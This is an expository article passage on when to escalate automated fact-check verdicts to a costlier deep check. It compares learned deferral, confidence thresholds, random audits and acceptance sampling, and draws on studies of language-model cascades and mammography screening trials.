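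Each training record contains a case, the right answer and the decision-maker's answer. The system learns to predict the answer and to choose when to pass the case to the decision-maker. Its loss depends on its own error when it predicts and on the decision-maker's error when it passes, and the operator can add a fixed penalty for passing. When the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to the reject option that Chow studied.

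Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal reoffending and health data, using simulated decision-makers. In one test, the decision-maker had extra information but gave unreliable answers for one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to pass it fewer cases from that group and more from the other. The best combinations were more accurate than the model or the decision-maker alone, so a less accurate upper tier can still help if the system selects the right cases to escalate.

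Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more possible answer. A claim checker built this way would divide a total score of 1 among "true", "false" and "send up". For each training record, the loss is

−ln(score for the right verdict) − m ln(score for "send up"),

where m is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. With enough data, the score for each verdict approaches its probability divided by 1 + q, and the score for "send up" approaches q/(1 + q). The system therefore sends a claim up when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best verdict.

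For the waiting-list claim, the best verdict scores 0.85/1.99 = 0.43 and "send up" scores 0.99/1.99 = 0.50, so the claim goes up. For the minister claim, all three options score 0.33. This version of the loss includes no cost for consulting the expert. Mozannar and Sontag note that an operator can add one, which would break the tie in favour of keeping the claim at the lower tier.

Training the two parts together also lets the model concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. In one test with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system reached 70.1% accuracy. A system that trained separate models of the task and the expert, then compared their confidence, reached 62.3%.

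The method needs the deep check's past verdicts because nothing else in the training data shows where that check is reliable. It also needs a separate source for the right answers. Many fact-checking desks have only the deep check's verdict as a reference, so their records would show the deep check as right every time, and the system would learn only to predict the first checker's mistakes. To avoid this, a desk could use later corrections or have a panel review some of the deep verdicts. The system also needs deep verdicts on some claims that the first checker was confident about, or it will learn nothing about them.

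### When confidence is enough

This training is unnecessary if ranking claims by confidence already ranks them by how much they would benefit from a deeper check, but Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which it may not.

The upper tier may be a specialist, such as a doctor. Suppose the doctor is right about 99% of health claims but only 50% of tax claims, and the first checker is 80% sure about a health claim and 60% sure about a tax claim. A rule that escalates the least certain claim first would send the doctor the tax claim, even though the doctor would probably make that verdict worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a similar case with a general image classifier and a second network trained mostly on dogs. Escalating based on the first network's confidence alone sent the second network uncertain images of all kinds, while a rule based on both networks' confidence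 improved accuracy by sending it mainly images of dogs.

The labels may also be unreliable. Another experiment used random labels for the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither network could do better than chance on these categories, but the confidence rule kept escalating them. A trained rule learned not to, and a desk should likewise not escalate the minister claim.

Finally, the mix of cases may change after training. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two networks on data in which many categories were rare, then tested them on equal numbers from every category. The larger network performed better on the rare categories. A trained rule learned to escalate those cases, while a confidence rule did not account for the larger network's advantage.

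Their simplest trained rule uses the four outcomes directly. The operator runs both models on cases with known answers and scores each case +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. A small network then learns to predict this score from the first model's probabilities, so the system can decide whether to use the second model without running it first.

Such rules don't always beat confidence, which worked about as well when both models were generalists. If the first model's output doesn't help predict where the second will fail, a trained rule can do little more than rank by confidence. It can also fit chance patterns in its training data. This happened when the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other images, which made its strengths harder to predict.

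### Estimating the benefit directly

Researchers have since applied similar rules to language models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* compared scores trained to predict whether the first model was correct with scores trained to predict the gain from using the next model. Both kinds of score used the same representation of the prompt and answer. Training on the gain improved two-model cascades by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on four of five benchmarks and made almost no difference on the fifth.

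An escalation rule trained on the score of +1, 0 or −1 has few examples to learn from, because the score is zero for most cases. The rule could instead be trained on how much more probability the expensive model gives to the right answer, but *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, warns that this is a different quantity and a poor training target. Raising the probability given to the right verdict from 0.60 to 0.95 leaves a true-or-false verdict unchanged, while a smaller rise from 0.45 to 0.55 corrects a mistake.

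RASER estimates the chance that a deeper search will improve an answer. It uses six features of the first search and answer, including how well the retrieved passages matched the question, and needs no extra call to a language model. When one model was asked who married the author of *Young Man Luther*, the first search returned passages about Luther's family, and the model answered "I don't know." RASER put the chance of improvement at 0.51, above its threshold of 0.20, so a deeper search followed. It identified the author, Erik Erikson, and then his wife, Joan.

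RASER's results on a set of difficult questions varied by model. With GPT-OSS-120B, it achieved about a third of the gain from searching deeper on every question, using less than a fifth of the extra tokens. With Mistral Small, it achieved about a fifth of the gain using roughly a quarter of the extra tokens, which is no better than would be expected from escalating at random.

Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem predicting which answers would improve if the system read more pages. Those predictions had an AUROC of only 0.60, although their predictions of how many tokens the reading would use explained 93% of the variation. The token predictions helped when few tokens were available. With 10% of the tokens needed to escalate every question, ranking by predicted benefit per token corrected 6 answers out of 18 escalations, while ranking by predicted benefit alone corrected 1 out of 11.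 When 50% were available, a simple rule based on the search scores did better than both.

It may be easier to estimate the benefit for a whole type of task. Jin and colleagues tried two methods of choosing task by task, and neither beat a simple fixed setup. But when they tested models on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark and used the better one for the rest of that benchmark, they got higher performance at lower cost than by always using the stronger model. A desk could run a similar pilot on health claims, crime statistics and quotations.

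### Scarce verdicts and a changing upper tier

Deep verdicts may be too scarce to train on. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) found that learned deferral became much less accurate as the number of expert labels fell, and calls it unrealistic in many settings to ask each expert for tens of thousands of labels. Its proposed method, which doesn't train a deferral model, used 1,500 expert labels and could match learned systems with up to 91.3% fewer labels. Even 1,500 is a lot for a fact-checking desk. At its 2025 rate, Full Fact would need more than two years to publish that many fact checks.

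Mozannar and Sontag reduce the need for labels by learning to predict when the expert will be wrong. In one test, they used human labels for 5,000 images to estimate where a typical annotator would err on another 50,000. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a system based on confidence scores and 95.2% for the annotator alone. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people often make similar mistakes. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses a few examples of an expert's work to generate artificial labels and to adapt to new experts. On three datasets, its system performed nearly as well as one trained with full information. But a few examples may not reveal a weakness that appears only on rare claims.

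Another objection is that the upper tier changes when an operator replaces its model or a desk hires new reviewers. In the RASER experiments, the share of questions that clearly benefited from deeper retrieval ranged from 14% to 38% across six models, so a rule trained for one model could be badly wrong for another.

The same reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and recovers for a while after lunch. Its method uses the expert's recent performance to decide whether to defer. If a tired reviewer's chance of being right about the waiting-list claim fell from 0.99 to 0.88, a deep check would prevent only 30 units of expected harm, less than the 50 needed to justify it. The desk would do better to wait until the reviewer had rested, provided the delay did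 less harm than the 90 units the desk would gain from the later check.

Relying on recent verdicts keeps the estimates current but leaves fewer examples to learn from. A desk with only a few dozen recent deep checks could estimate the average benefit of a deep check for each type of claim, then rank claims within each type by confidence.

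## Checking everything, or a random share

Confidence, harm and expected benefit are estimates, and any rule that relies on them leaves some claims without a deep check. In the running example, the rule accepts 800 of the 1,000 verdicts from the cheap check, and 40 of those 800 are wrong. Some critics would deep-check every claim, because AI is making deep checks cheap. Others would deep-check a random share of the accepted claims, because people can exploit a known rule and the operator would otherwise never see the wrong verdicts that the rule accepts.

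### The argument from falling costs

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 new photographs from the social network X overnight. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, had first tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples. It was finishing the last of the photographs the next morning.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, a version that wasn't released until June 2005. It traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wore different clothes. Many of the other checks drew on older fact-checks, which Caulfield considers normal because most fact-checking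 repeats earlier work.

Caulfield concludes that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process that AI runs largely in batches. He expects the profession to thrive and says the AI's work still needs human validation.

He judged the checks himself and gives no count of errors, so the experiment can't show how often the agent is wrong. He read finished explanations, and a persuasive explanation can hide a mistake from someone who doesn't know the answer. He also chose which checks to show. Even if an independent judge had confirmed all 82, the error rate on similar photographs could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) published a test, designed by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, that is easier to score. The testers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by news agency photojournalists and asked for each photograph's location,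 date and source, so they could mark every answer right or wrong.

Caulfield doesn't give a cost, but other 2026 figures are low. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave AI agents instructions based on the guidelines used by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. With GPT-4o-mini, each check cost 0.4 cents in model fees, and 74.2% of the verdicts were right. With the larger GPT-4o, each check cost 7 cents, and 74.8% were right. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports using GPT-5.1 to check claims that include images for 1.3 cents each, plus 0.3 cents for an image search.

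In *VEX-Bench*, checking an article cost 18 cents on average, including about 11.5 cents for searches at 2.5 cents each. If each search cost a tenth of a cent, as in FIRE, the total would be about 7 cents. Human time costs far more. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a model judges a single fact in about 2 seconds for about 0.3 cents, while an expert needs about 6 minutes. Even at the US federal minimum wage, those 6 minutes cost 73 cents.

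Suppose that in the running example each mistake adds 1,000 units of loss and each deep check adds 50. Deep-checking every claim gives a total loss of 70,000 units, while escalating only the 200 least certain claims gives 55,000. Checking everything becomes the better policy if each deep check adds less than about 31 units. At 10 units per check, its total loss is 30,000, compared with 47,000 for escalating 200 claims. By the same reasoning, an 18-cent check that raises the chance of a right verdict by 3 percentage points is worthwhile whenever a mistake costs more than about $6.

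### What cheap checks leave unsolved

The calculation assumes that the deep check stays 98% accurate as it gets cheaper. When Chen and colleagues let their agents search the open web, accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 62.9%, depending on the model. The claims came from published fact-checks and were probably harder than average, but these agents are not accurate enough to replace the deep check in the example. Some of the always-search results showed that applying a less accurate check to every claim can also do harm. Paying more may not help either, since *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI systems that verify citations, found that agents cost two to five times as much as a single model call without a proportional gain.

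An agent also cannot access some evidence. Renée DiResta (2026) warns in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that many websites are hostile to bots.

Human validation is a harder limit. Full Fact's software leaves tens of thousands of sentences each weekday after filtering. Agents could check 10,000 of them for about $1,800, at 18 cents each. But if a journalist spent five minutes validating each result, the work would take more than 830 hours, and Full Fact's 15 journalists together work perhaps 120 hours a day. The journalists would again have to choose which results to validate.

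X has automated much of the writing of Community Notes, the corrections that appear under posts. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that AI bots wrote about 10% of notes in November 2025. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of the visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. People still form the upper tier, because a note appears only after raters with differing perspectives agree on it. Drafts that are never approved can still do damage. In October 2025, one wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017, and screenshots of it spread.

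Even a system built to check everything may use tiers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) argue that every claim needs checking every time, because a tired person will forget. Their company had sent out an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with a case he had only written about. The system their company sells has two inexpensive models read every claim. If either is not confident that the source supports the claim, the system consults a slower, costlier model.

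On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, the two inexpensive models settled 5,911 (20%) by themselves and got 74 of those wrong, an accuracy of 98.7%. Hobbs and Hinson could count the errors only because people had already labelled the claims. In ordinary use, someone would have to recheck claims that the system had accepted with confidence to find such errors.

### Inspecting a random sample

Factories have long had to decide how many finished goods to inspect. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) developed a method for goods that arrive in batches, now called acceptance sampling. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch. If the number of defects is within a set limit, the inspector accepts the batch. Otherwise, the inspector examines every remaining item.

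The sample size and the limit depend on how much risk the buyer will take of accepting a bad batch. In one of their examples, a batch has 1,000 parts, and the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 5% are defective. The inspector examines 130 parts and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. If the factory normally produces 1% defective parts, the inspector examines an average of 164 parts per batch, including the batches that fail and are inspected in full.

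Taking the smallest possible sample can increase the total work. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compare plans for batches of 1,000 parts that normally contain 0.45% defective parts. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, inspectors check an average of 340 parts per batch, because 29% of normal batches fail and need full inspection. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gives the same protection against bad batches, but only 4% of normal batches fail, so the average falls to 205.

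The main advantage of random sampling for claim checking is that it doesn't depend on the checker's confidence. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence is as likely to be sampled as one at 94%, whereas figures based only on escalated claims would omit both.

### Inspecting someone who knows the rule

Unlike machine parts, people who spread false claims may try to avoid inspection. If they know that a desk never deep-checks verdicts above 93% confidence, they can look for wording that gets a false claim above that level. Random selection leaves them unsure which claims the desk will check.

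*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem using the example of a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. The hospital first sets the probability of auditing each access and the punishment for a violation. An employee who knows both then chooses the most rewarding violation. The model assumes employees know both because an audit should still work when its rules are public. Punishment also harms the hospital, since heavy fines can create a fearful workplace.

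In a simplified version, a violator gains g if nobody audits the violation, and gains nothing and pays a penalty x if somebody does. With audit probability a, the expected gain is

(1 − a)g − ax,

which is negative when a > g/(g + x). Auditing 100 of 800 claims makes a equal to 0.125, so the audit deters a violator if the penalty is more than seven times the gain. If a fixed rule makes the audit probability zero for some claims, no penalty can deter anyone from making them.

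Claims don't all have to be audited with the same probability. If the penalty is 20, deterring a lie that gains its author 10 takes an audit probability above a third, while deterring one that gains 1 takes only about 5%. The penalty may be hard to impose, though, on someone who can open a new account for free.

Long before online misinformation, Melvin Dresher (1962) worked out how to use a limited number of inspections on events such as possible nuclear tests, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the hospital model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise for certain cases. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers many violators with different motives, and plans for the case where they settle on the responses that are worst for the auditor.

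### Auditing the 800 accepted claims

Suppose a desk deep-checks 100 of the 800 accepted claims in the running example, chosen at random. This costs 5,000 units, and the sample should contain about five of the 40 mistakes. If it contains exactly five, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. The desk therefore can't rule out that the accepted verdicts are no better than the cheap checker's overall error rate of 10%. A larger sample can:

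| Claims audited | Cost (units) | Mistakes in the sample | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10 | 3% to 8% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 20 | 4% to 7% |

A desk that can't do 400 audits at once can combine results from several batches, as long as the checker's error rate stays about the same.

The desk can also use a stratified sample, which divides the claims into groups and draws some from each. Suppose 100 of the 800 claims concern a new epidemic and contain 30 of the mistakes, while the other 700 contain 10. The desk audits 30 epidemic claims and finds nine mistakes, then audits 70 of the others and finds one. Scaling each result up to its whole group gives an estimate of 30 + 10 = 40 mistakes, or 5% of all claims.

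The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically miss, is about 1.5 percentage points for this sample and 2.0 for an ordinary random sample of 100 claims. An ordinary sample would need about 170 claims to be as precise. The desk can also see from the stratified sample where the checker is failing. With 30% of the epidemic verdicts wrong, each deep check there prevents an expected (0.98 − 0.70) × 1,000 = 280 units of harm, so the desk should check the remaining 70.

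These figures assume that the auditors identify every mistake correctly, just as Dodge and Romig assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect. But the deep check in the example is wrong 2% of the time. For true-or-false verdicts, it would disagree with about 4.9 of the five wrong verdicts in the sample and 1.9 of the 95 right ones. The desk would see about seven disagreements, and would overestimate the error rate unless it corrected for the deep check's mistakes or had someone else review the disagreements.

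The desk also needs to decide what error rate would justify deep-checking all the accepted claims. Under the earlier 0.93 threshold, any rate above 7% would, so an estimate of 2% to 11% is inconclusive. Dodge and Romig's double sampling suits this situation. The inspector starts with a small sample, accepts the batch if the sample has few defects and inspects the whole batch if it has many. If the number falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample before deciding.

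### Combining a threshold with a random audit

Most of a random audit's budget goes to claims that the cheap check already got right. In the sample of 100, the deep check uses 5,000 units, corrects about five mistakes and introduces two, for a net gain worth 3,000 units. The other 2,000 units go toward learning how well the threshold works. The audited verdicts can also help train an escalation rule.

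Giving every claim an equal chance of being audited also means spending time on trivial ones. In the earlier example, where 50 of the 1,000 claims were dangerous, only about five of the 100 audits would go to dangerous claims. The 800 accepted verdicts in that example included two dangerous mistakes, and a random sample of 100 would miss both about 77% of the time. Dodge and Romig make an exception to sampling for features vital to a product's working, which may need full inspection where feasible.

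The usual compromise is to escalate claims below a confidence threshold and audit a random share of the rest. A desk can also deep-check every claim it considers dangerous, or make those claims more likely to be selected. If each mistake adds 1,000 units of loss, escalating 200 claims and auditing 100 of the other 800 gives a total loss of 57,000 units. That is 2,000 more than using the threshold alone, but 13,000 less than deep-checking everything at 50 units per claim.

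The extra 2,000 units insure against a failure of the confidence scores. Suppose the scores stop working for one batch, and 80 of the 800 accepted verdicts are wrong instead of 40. The audit would then produce a net gain of 3,000 units, and deep-checking the other 700 claims would add another 21,000. If the audit always revealed such a failure, it would at least break even over many batches as long as the scores failed in at least one batch in 13.

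## Do confidence scores pick out the mistakes?

An operator who escalates by confidence assumes that the least certain verdicts contain more than their share of the mistakes. In the running example, the 200 least certain claims include 60 of the 100 mistakes. But that figure is invented, and people who would rather deep-check every claim, or a random share, doubt that real scores do as well. Tests on working systems have given mixed results, partly because a score can look useful when it isn't.

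### Why beating no escalation proves little

Adding escalation to a lower-tier checker usually raises accuracy. If the upper tier is more accurate on average, this happens even when the escalated claims are chosen at random. In the running example, random escalation cut the errors from 100 to 84.

With random escalation, expected accuracy follows a straight line from the lower tier's accuracy at an escalation rate of zero to the upper tier's at 100%. Only accuracy above that line, at the same escalation rate, is evidence that the confidence score helps.

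### A score that found the mistakes

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran this control on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The lower tier was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the upper tier was the 12-billion version. They used 250 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The small model answered each question ten times, and they took its most common answer as final.

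The small model answered 37.2% of the questions correctly and the large one 48.4%. Entropy separated the small model's mistakes from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.871, and with an AUROC of 0.863 on a separate sample of 150 questions. Sending the 56% of questions with the highest entropy to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the same share was sent at random. This nine-point difference was the largest at any reported escalation rate.

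The two models together also beat the large model alone, because the small model kept some questions that the large one would have got wrong. The small model had already answered 13.5% of the escalated questions correctly, and the large model changed about a third of those to wrong answers. Entropy predicted less well which mistakes the large model would correct (AUROC 0.734), because it is calculated only from the small model's answers.

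### Scores that only track difficulty

An earlier test had looked almost as good. Pishehvar and colleagues had written arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty, with longer numbers and more operations. On 96 of these problems, entropy separated the small model's mistakes from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another.

Ranking the problems by the number of digits times the number of operations, which a simple program can compute from the question, gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. Comparing ten answers per problem had not improved on this ranking.

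Entropy beat random escalation by up to seven points on the arithmetic problems because it flagged the harder problems, which contained more of the mistakes. A comparison with random escalation alone would not have exposed this reliance on difficulty. A difficulty control is a stricter test because the score has to beat a ranking made from the question alone.

GSM8K questions have no difficulty rating, so Pishehvar and colleagues instead used the number of lines of calculation in the reference solution. That count had an AUROC of 0.649, far below the 0.871 for entropy. The GSM8K result is more convincing because entropy did better even though the count comes from the answer key, which a working system would not have.

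Difficulty can also be a poor guide to which questions are worth escalating, because escalation often helps most on questions of middling difficulty. On GSM8K, the number of calculation lines was barely better than chance at predicting which answers the large model would correct (AUROC 0.522). Pishehvar and colleagues therefore ran a second control, based on how often escalation helped on other questions of similar difficulty. They recommend comparing a score with whichever control does better.

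A similar control for claims could use length, topic or the presence of a statistic. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims in the running example contain a number, and those 200 include 60 of the mistakes. A desk that escalated every claim with a number would end with 44 errors, as many as a desk that used the confidence score, and it could find those claims with a text search.

A score's usefulness can reverse from one set of questions to another. The average probability of the words in the small model's answer had an AUROC of 0.647 for finding mistakes on GSM8K, but 0.431 and 0.433 on the arithmetic problems. A value below 0.5 means the more confident answers were wrong slightly more often, so escalating the least confident would tend to do worse than choosing at random. Either arithmetic result alone could be due to chance. But the same score had an AUROC of 0.857 in a pilot with 15 problems,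 which shows how badly a small test can mislead.

### When no score could help much

A perfect escalation rule would escalate exactly the questions that only the large model gets right. It would beat using the large model for everything by the share of questions that only the small model gets right. That share was 8.8% on GSM8K but 2.1% on the arithmetic problems, where even a perfect confidence score could hardly have beaten the large model. Researchers can calculate this share before testing any confidence score, using only the two models' answers and the answer key.

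After such a check, Pishehvar and colleagues dropped a third set of questions, PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In a small preliminary sample, the large model answered 28% correctly and the small one 12%, and the large model got every question right that the small one did. On the remaining 72%, escalating to the large model would only have produced a second wrong answer. The models lacked the facts, so the system needed to search for them.

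### What the score itself costs

Semantic entropy takes several answers from the cheap model for every question, including the questions it never escalates. Let k be the number of answers, and let the large model cost γ times as much per answer as the small one. With one small-model answer as the unit, escalating a share r of the questions costs k + rγ per question, while using the large model for everything costs γ. Escalation is therefore cheaper only when

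k + rγ < γ, which rearranges to γ > k/(1 − r).

Sampling the small model ten times and escalating 10% of questions saves compute only if the large model uses more than 10/0.9 = 11.1 times as much compute per answer as the small one. This threshold rises to 14.3 at a 30% escalation rate, and to almost 23 at the 56% rate that worked best on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the real ratio at about 12 from the sizes of the two models. Their most accurate policy therefore used as much compute per question as 16.7 small-model answers, 39% more than asking the large model every time.

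Taking fewer samples solved most of the problem. They repeated the test with fresh answers, which is why the ten-sample accuracy below differs from the earlier figure:

| Policy | Share sent to the large model | Accuracy | Cost per question (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| Entropy from 10 samples | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| Entropy from 5 samples | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
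| Entropy from 5 samples, plus word probabilities | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |

Five samples found the small model's mistakes as well as ten did, with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.862. Three samples did worse, at 0.791.

Sampling also makes a random control at the same escalation rate too easy to beat, because the control uses less compute. Random escalation needs only one small-model answer per question, so 11.6 units would be enough to send 88% of the questions to the large model. Its accuracy would then be about 47% at most, if one answer from the small model is no more accurate than the most common of five. Entropy still leads by about five points, compared with nine at equal escalation rates.

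The cost of repeated sampling matters less when the upper tier is much more expensive than the lower one. With ten samples per claim and a 20% escalation rate, escalation is cheaper than deep-checking every claim if the deep check costs more than 12.5 times as much as the cheap one. In the running example, it costs 50 times as much. A human check would usually be well above the 12.5-times threshold.

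An operator can also avoid repeated sampling by looking up how the cheap checker did on similar past questions. Pishehvar and colleagues tried this with a store of 150 GSM8K questions. This method cut the cost to 6.8 units per question, but its AUROC for finding mistakes was only 0.607. Building the store cost 3,300 units, so the method would become cheaper than the large model after about 635 questions.

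### A claim checker and its random control

Do Rosario and Atef's cascade, which combines Jev, a cheap checker, with Astra, an expensive language model, gives a more direct test because it works on claims. The cascade reached a balanced accuracy of 75.82 when they chose the threshold on the same 495 claims they used to score it. To avoid rewarding a lucky threshold, they then divided the claims into five parts, chose the threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, repeating this for each part. Over 200 different divisions, the average balanced accuracy was 74.10.

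| Policy | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev only | 73.27 | 23.23% | $0.05 |
| Random escalation of 30.9% | 73.36 | about 20.4% | $2.81 |
| Escalation by confidence | 74.10 | 19.22% | $2.92 |
| Astra only | 73.83 | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Escalation of exactly Jev's mistakes | 82.91 | 12.12% | $1.60 |

The 20.4% is an estimate, on the assumption that random escalation closes 30.9% of the gap between Jev and Astra.

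The cascade matched Astra's accuracy for a third of the price, but so did random escalation. Jev alone was within half a point of Astra, too small a difference to detect with this sample, so random escalation would roughly match Astra at any rate. The tie between the cascade and random escalation is therefore only weak evidence that the confidence score can't pick out mistakes.

Jev's confidence scores help somewhat in identifying its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.722. But Astra was right on only 34 of the 100 claims Jev got wrong, and it got 41 claims wrong that Jev had right. To raise accuracy much, escalating claims by confidence score would have to send Astra most of those 34 claims and few of the 41.

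Escalating claims by confidence score gave better results than escalating them at random at all six escalation rates that Do Rosario and Atef tried, by 0.65 to 2.51 points. This is encouraging, but the six comparisons use the same claims, and the sample is too small to rule out chance. The sample is also too small to show whether the cascade is more accurate than Astra, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.85 points worse to 4.15 points better. The cascade scored 0.83 points higher than Jev alone at 61 times the cost, and two runs of Jev on the same claims differed by about as much. The best threshold is uncertain too, since 669 of 1,000 attempts to choose one produced a threshold that escalates 17.2% of claims and 253 produced one that escalates 64.8%.

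The confidence score looks better on false passes. If 64.8% of claims went to Astra at random, about 34 of the 198 unsupported claims would get through. Escalating the same share by confidence let through 27. At the other five escalation rates, using confidence prevented roughly two to seven more false passes than random escalation would. These are small numbers, though, and the thresholds come from the same claims used in the comparison.

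The cascade still passes more unsupported claims than Astra does, by about five percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 9.1). The difference just misses the usual standard of significance after correction for the study's 13 tests (p = 0.057). An operator who chose the cascade for its balanced accuracy would probably accept more unsupported claims in return for the lower bill.

The comparison with Astra calls for caution because Do Rosario and Atef have a commercial interest in cheap claim verification. That interest doesn't explain why they included the random control, which weakens the case for their own cascade. The paper also corrects the flattering figure for the tuned threshold that Do Rosario had published in an earlier article.

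### The MASAI mammography trial

Those comparisons all use recorded answers. The best evidence from a live test of using a machine score to allocate second checks comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

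Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, which was almost the same size.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one, or within two years of the last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, the trial's preset limit for calling AI-supported screening no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught,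 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence that a screening programme can safely drop most second readings if it adopts the whole procedure, but much weaker evidence that the score identified the right examinations for a second reading. The radiologists could see the scores, as well as marks on suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. Removing second readings is unlikely to uncover more cancers by itself, so these aids probably account for many of the 76 extra detections. A third group with the same aids, but with second readings given to a random 7.2% of examinations, would have isolated the effect of using the score to assign second readings.

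The score also measures suspicion of cancer rather than uncertainty about the verdict. *Identifying normal mammograms*, a study of an earlier version of the software, explains that a score of 10 means the highest probability of cancer. If the software rates cancer as almost certain, the MASAI rule sends the image to two readers, while a rule based on confidence would accept the software's verdict.

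Ranking by suspicion and ranking by uncertainty pick out many of the same screening images, because cancer is so rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening. If the same share held in MASAI, only about 8% of the examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis at screening, so most of the highly suspicious images were also uncertain cases. The two rankings can differ sharply for claims. A claim with a 95% chance of being false ranks near the top by suspicion, but well below a claim with a 50% chance when ranked by uncertainty.

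The same software gave its top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers, so the MASAI rule would have assigned a single reader to more than half of them. Some of these cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible at screening, so a second reader would not have found them all.

### An experiment for claims

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, comes closer to testing the choice. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how software picked out women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The researchers then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to an MRI scan or no scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among the women who had the scan.

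The costly check clearly helped the women whom the score flagged. But the trial left out women with lower scores, so it can't show that the flagged women benefited more than the others would have. Testing the score would require giving the costly check to women on both sides of the threshold.

Claims are easier to study than patients, because one claim can go through both tiers. Researchers could take a random sample of the claims a system ordinarily receives and run both the cheap and the deep check on each. People doing deep checks would not see the cheap verdict or its confidence, and an independent panel would decide the right answer without seeing either tier's verdict. The researchers would set all thresholds beforehand, using other claims. They could then calculate the mistakes and false passes under a confidence threshold, a simple difficulty rule and random escalation, giving each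 policy the same total budget, including the cost of computing the score.

In the running example, the confidence score has a four-point advantage over random escalation. With similar error rates, a study would need about 200 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size. Detecting a one-point advantage would take about 1,900, nearly four times as many as Do Rosario and Atef had. Measuring false passes as precisely would take even more, because only the false or unsupported claims count.

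Astra could check 1,900 claims for about $17. The panel would be the main expense, because each member would need 190 hours at six minutes per claim. A platform or an AI developer is therefore better placed than a fact-checking desk to run the experiment first.

If the confidence threshold beat random escalation but not the difficulty rule, the operator could use the difficulty rule, which is simpler, and drop the confidence score. If neither rule beat random escalation, the operator would do better to escalate claims at random, which would at least give an unbiased estimate of how often the first-tier checker is wrong.

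## Confident mistakes and thresholds that go wrong unnoticed

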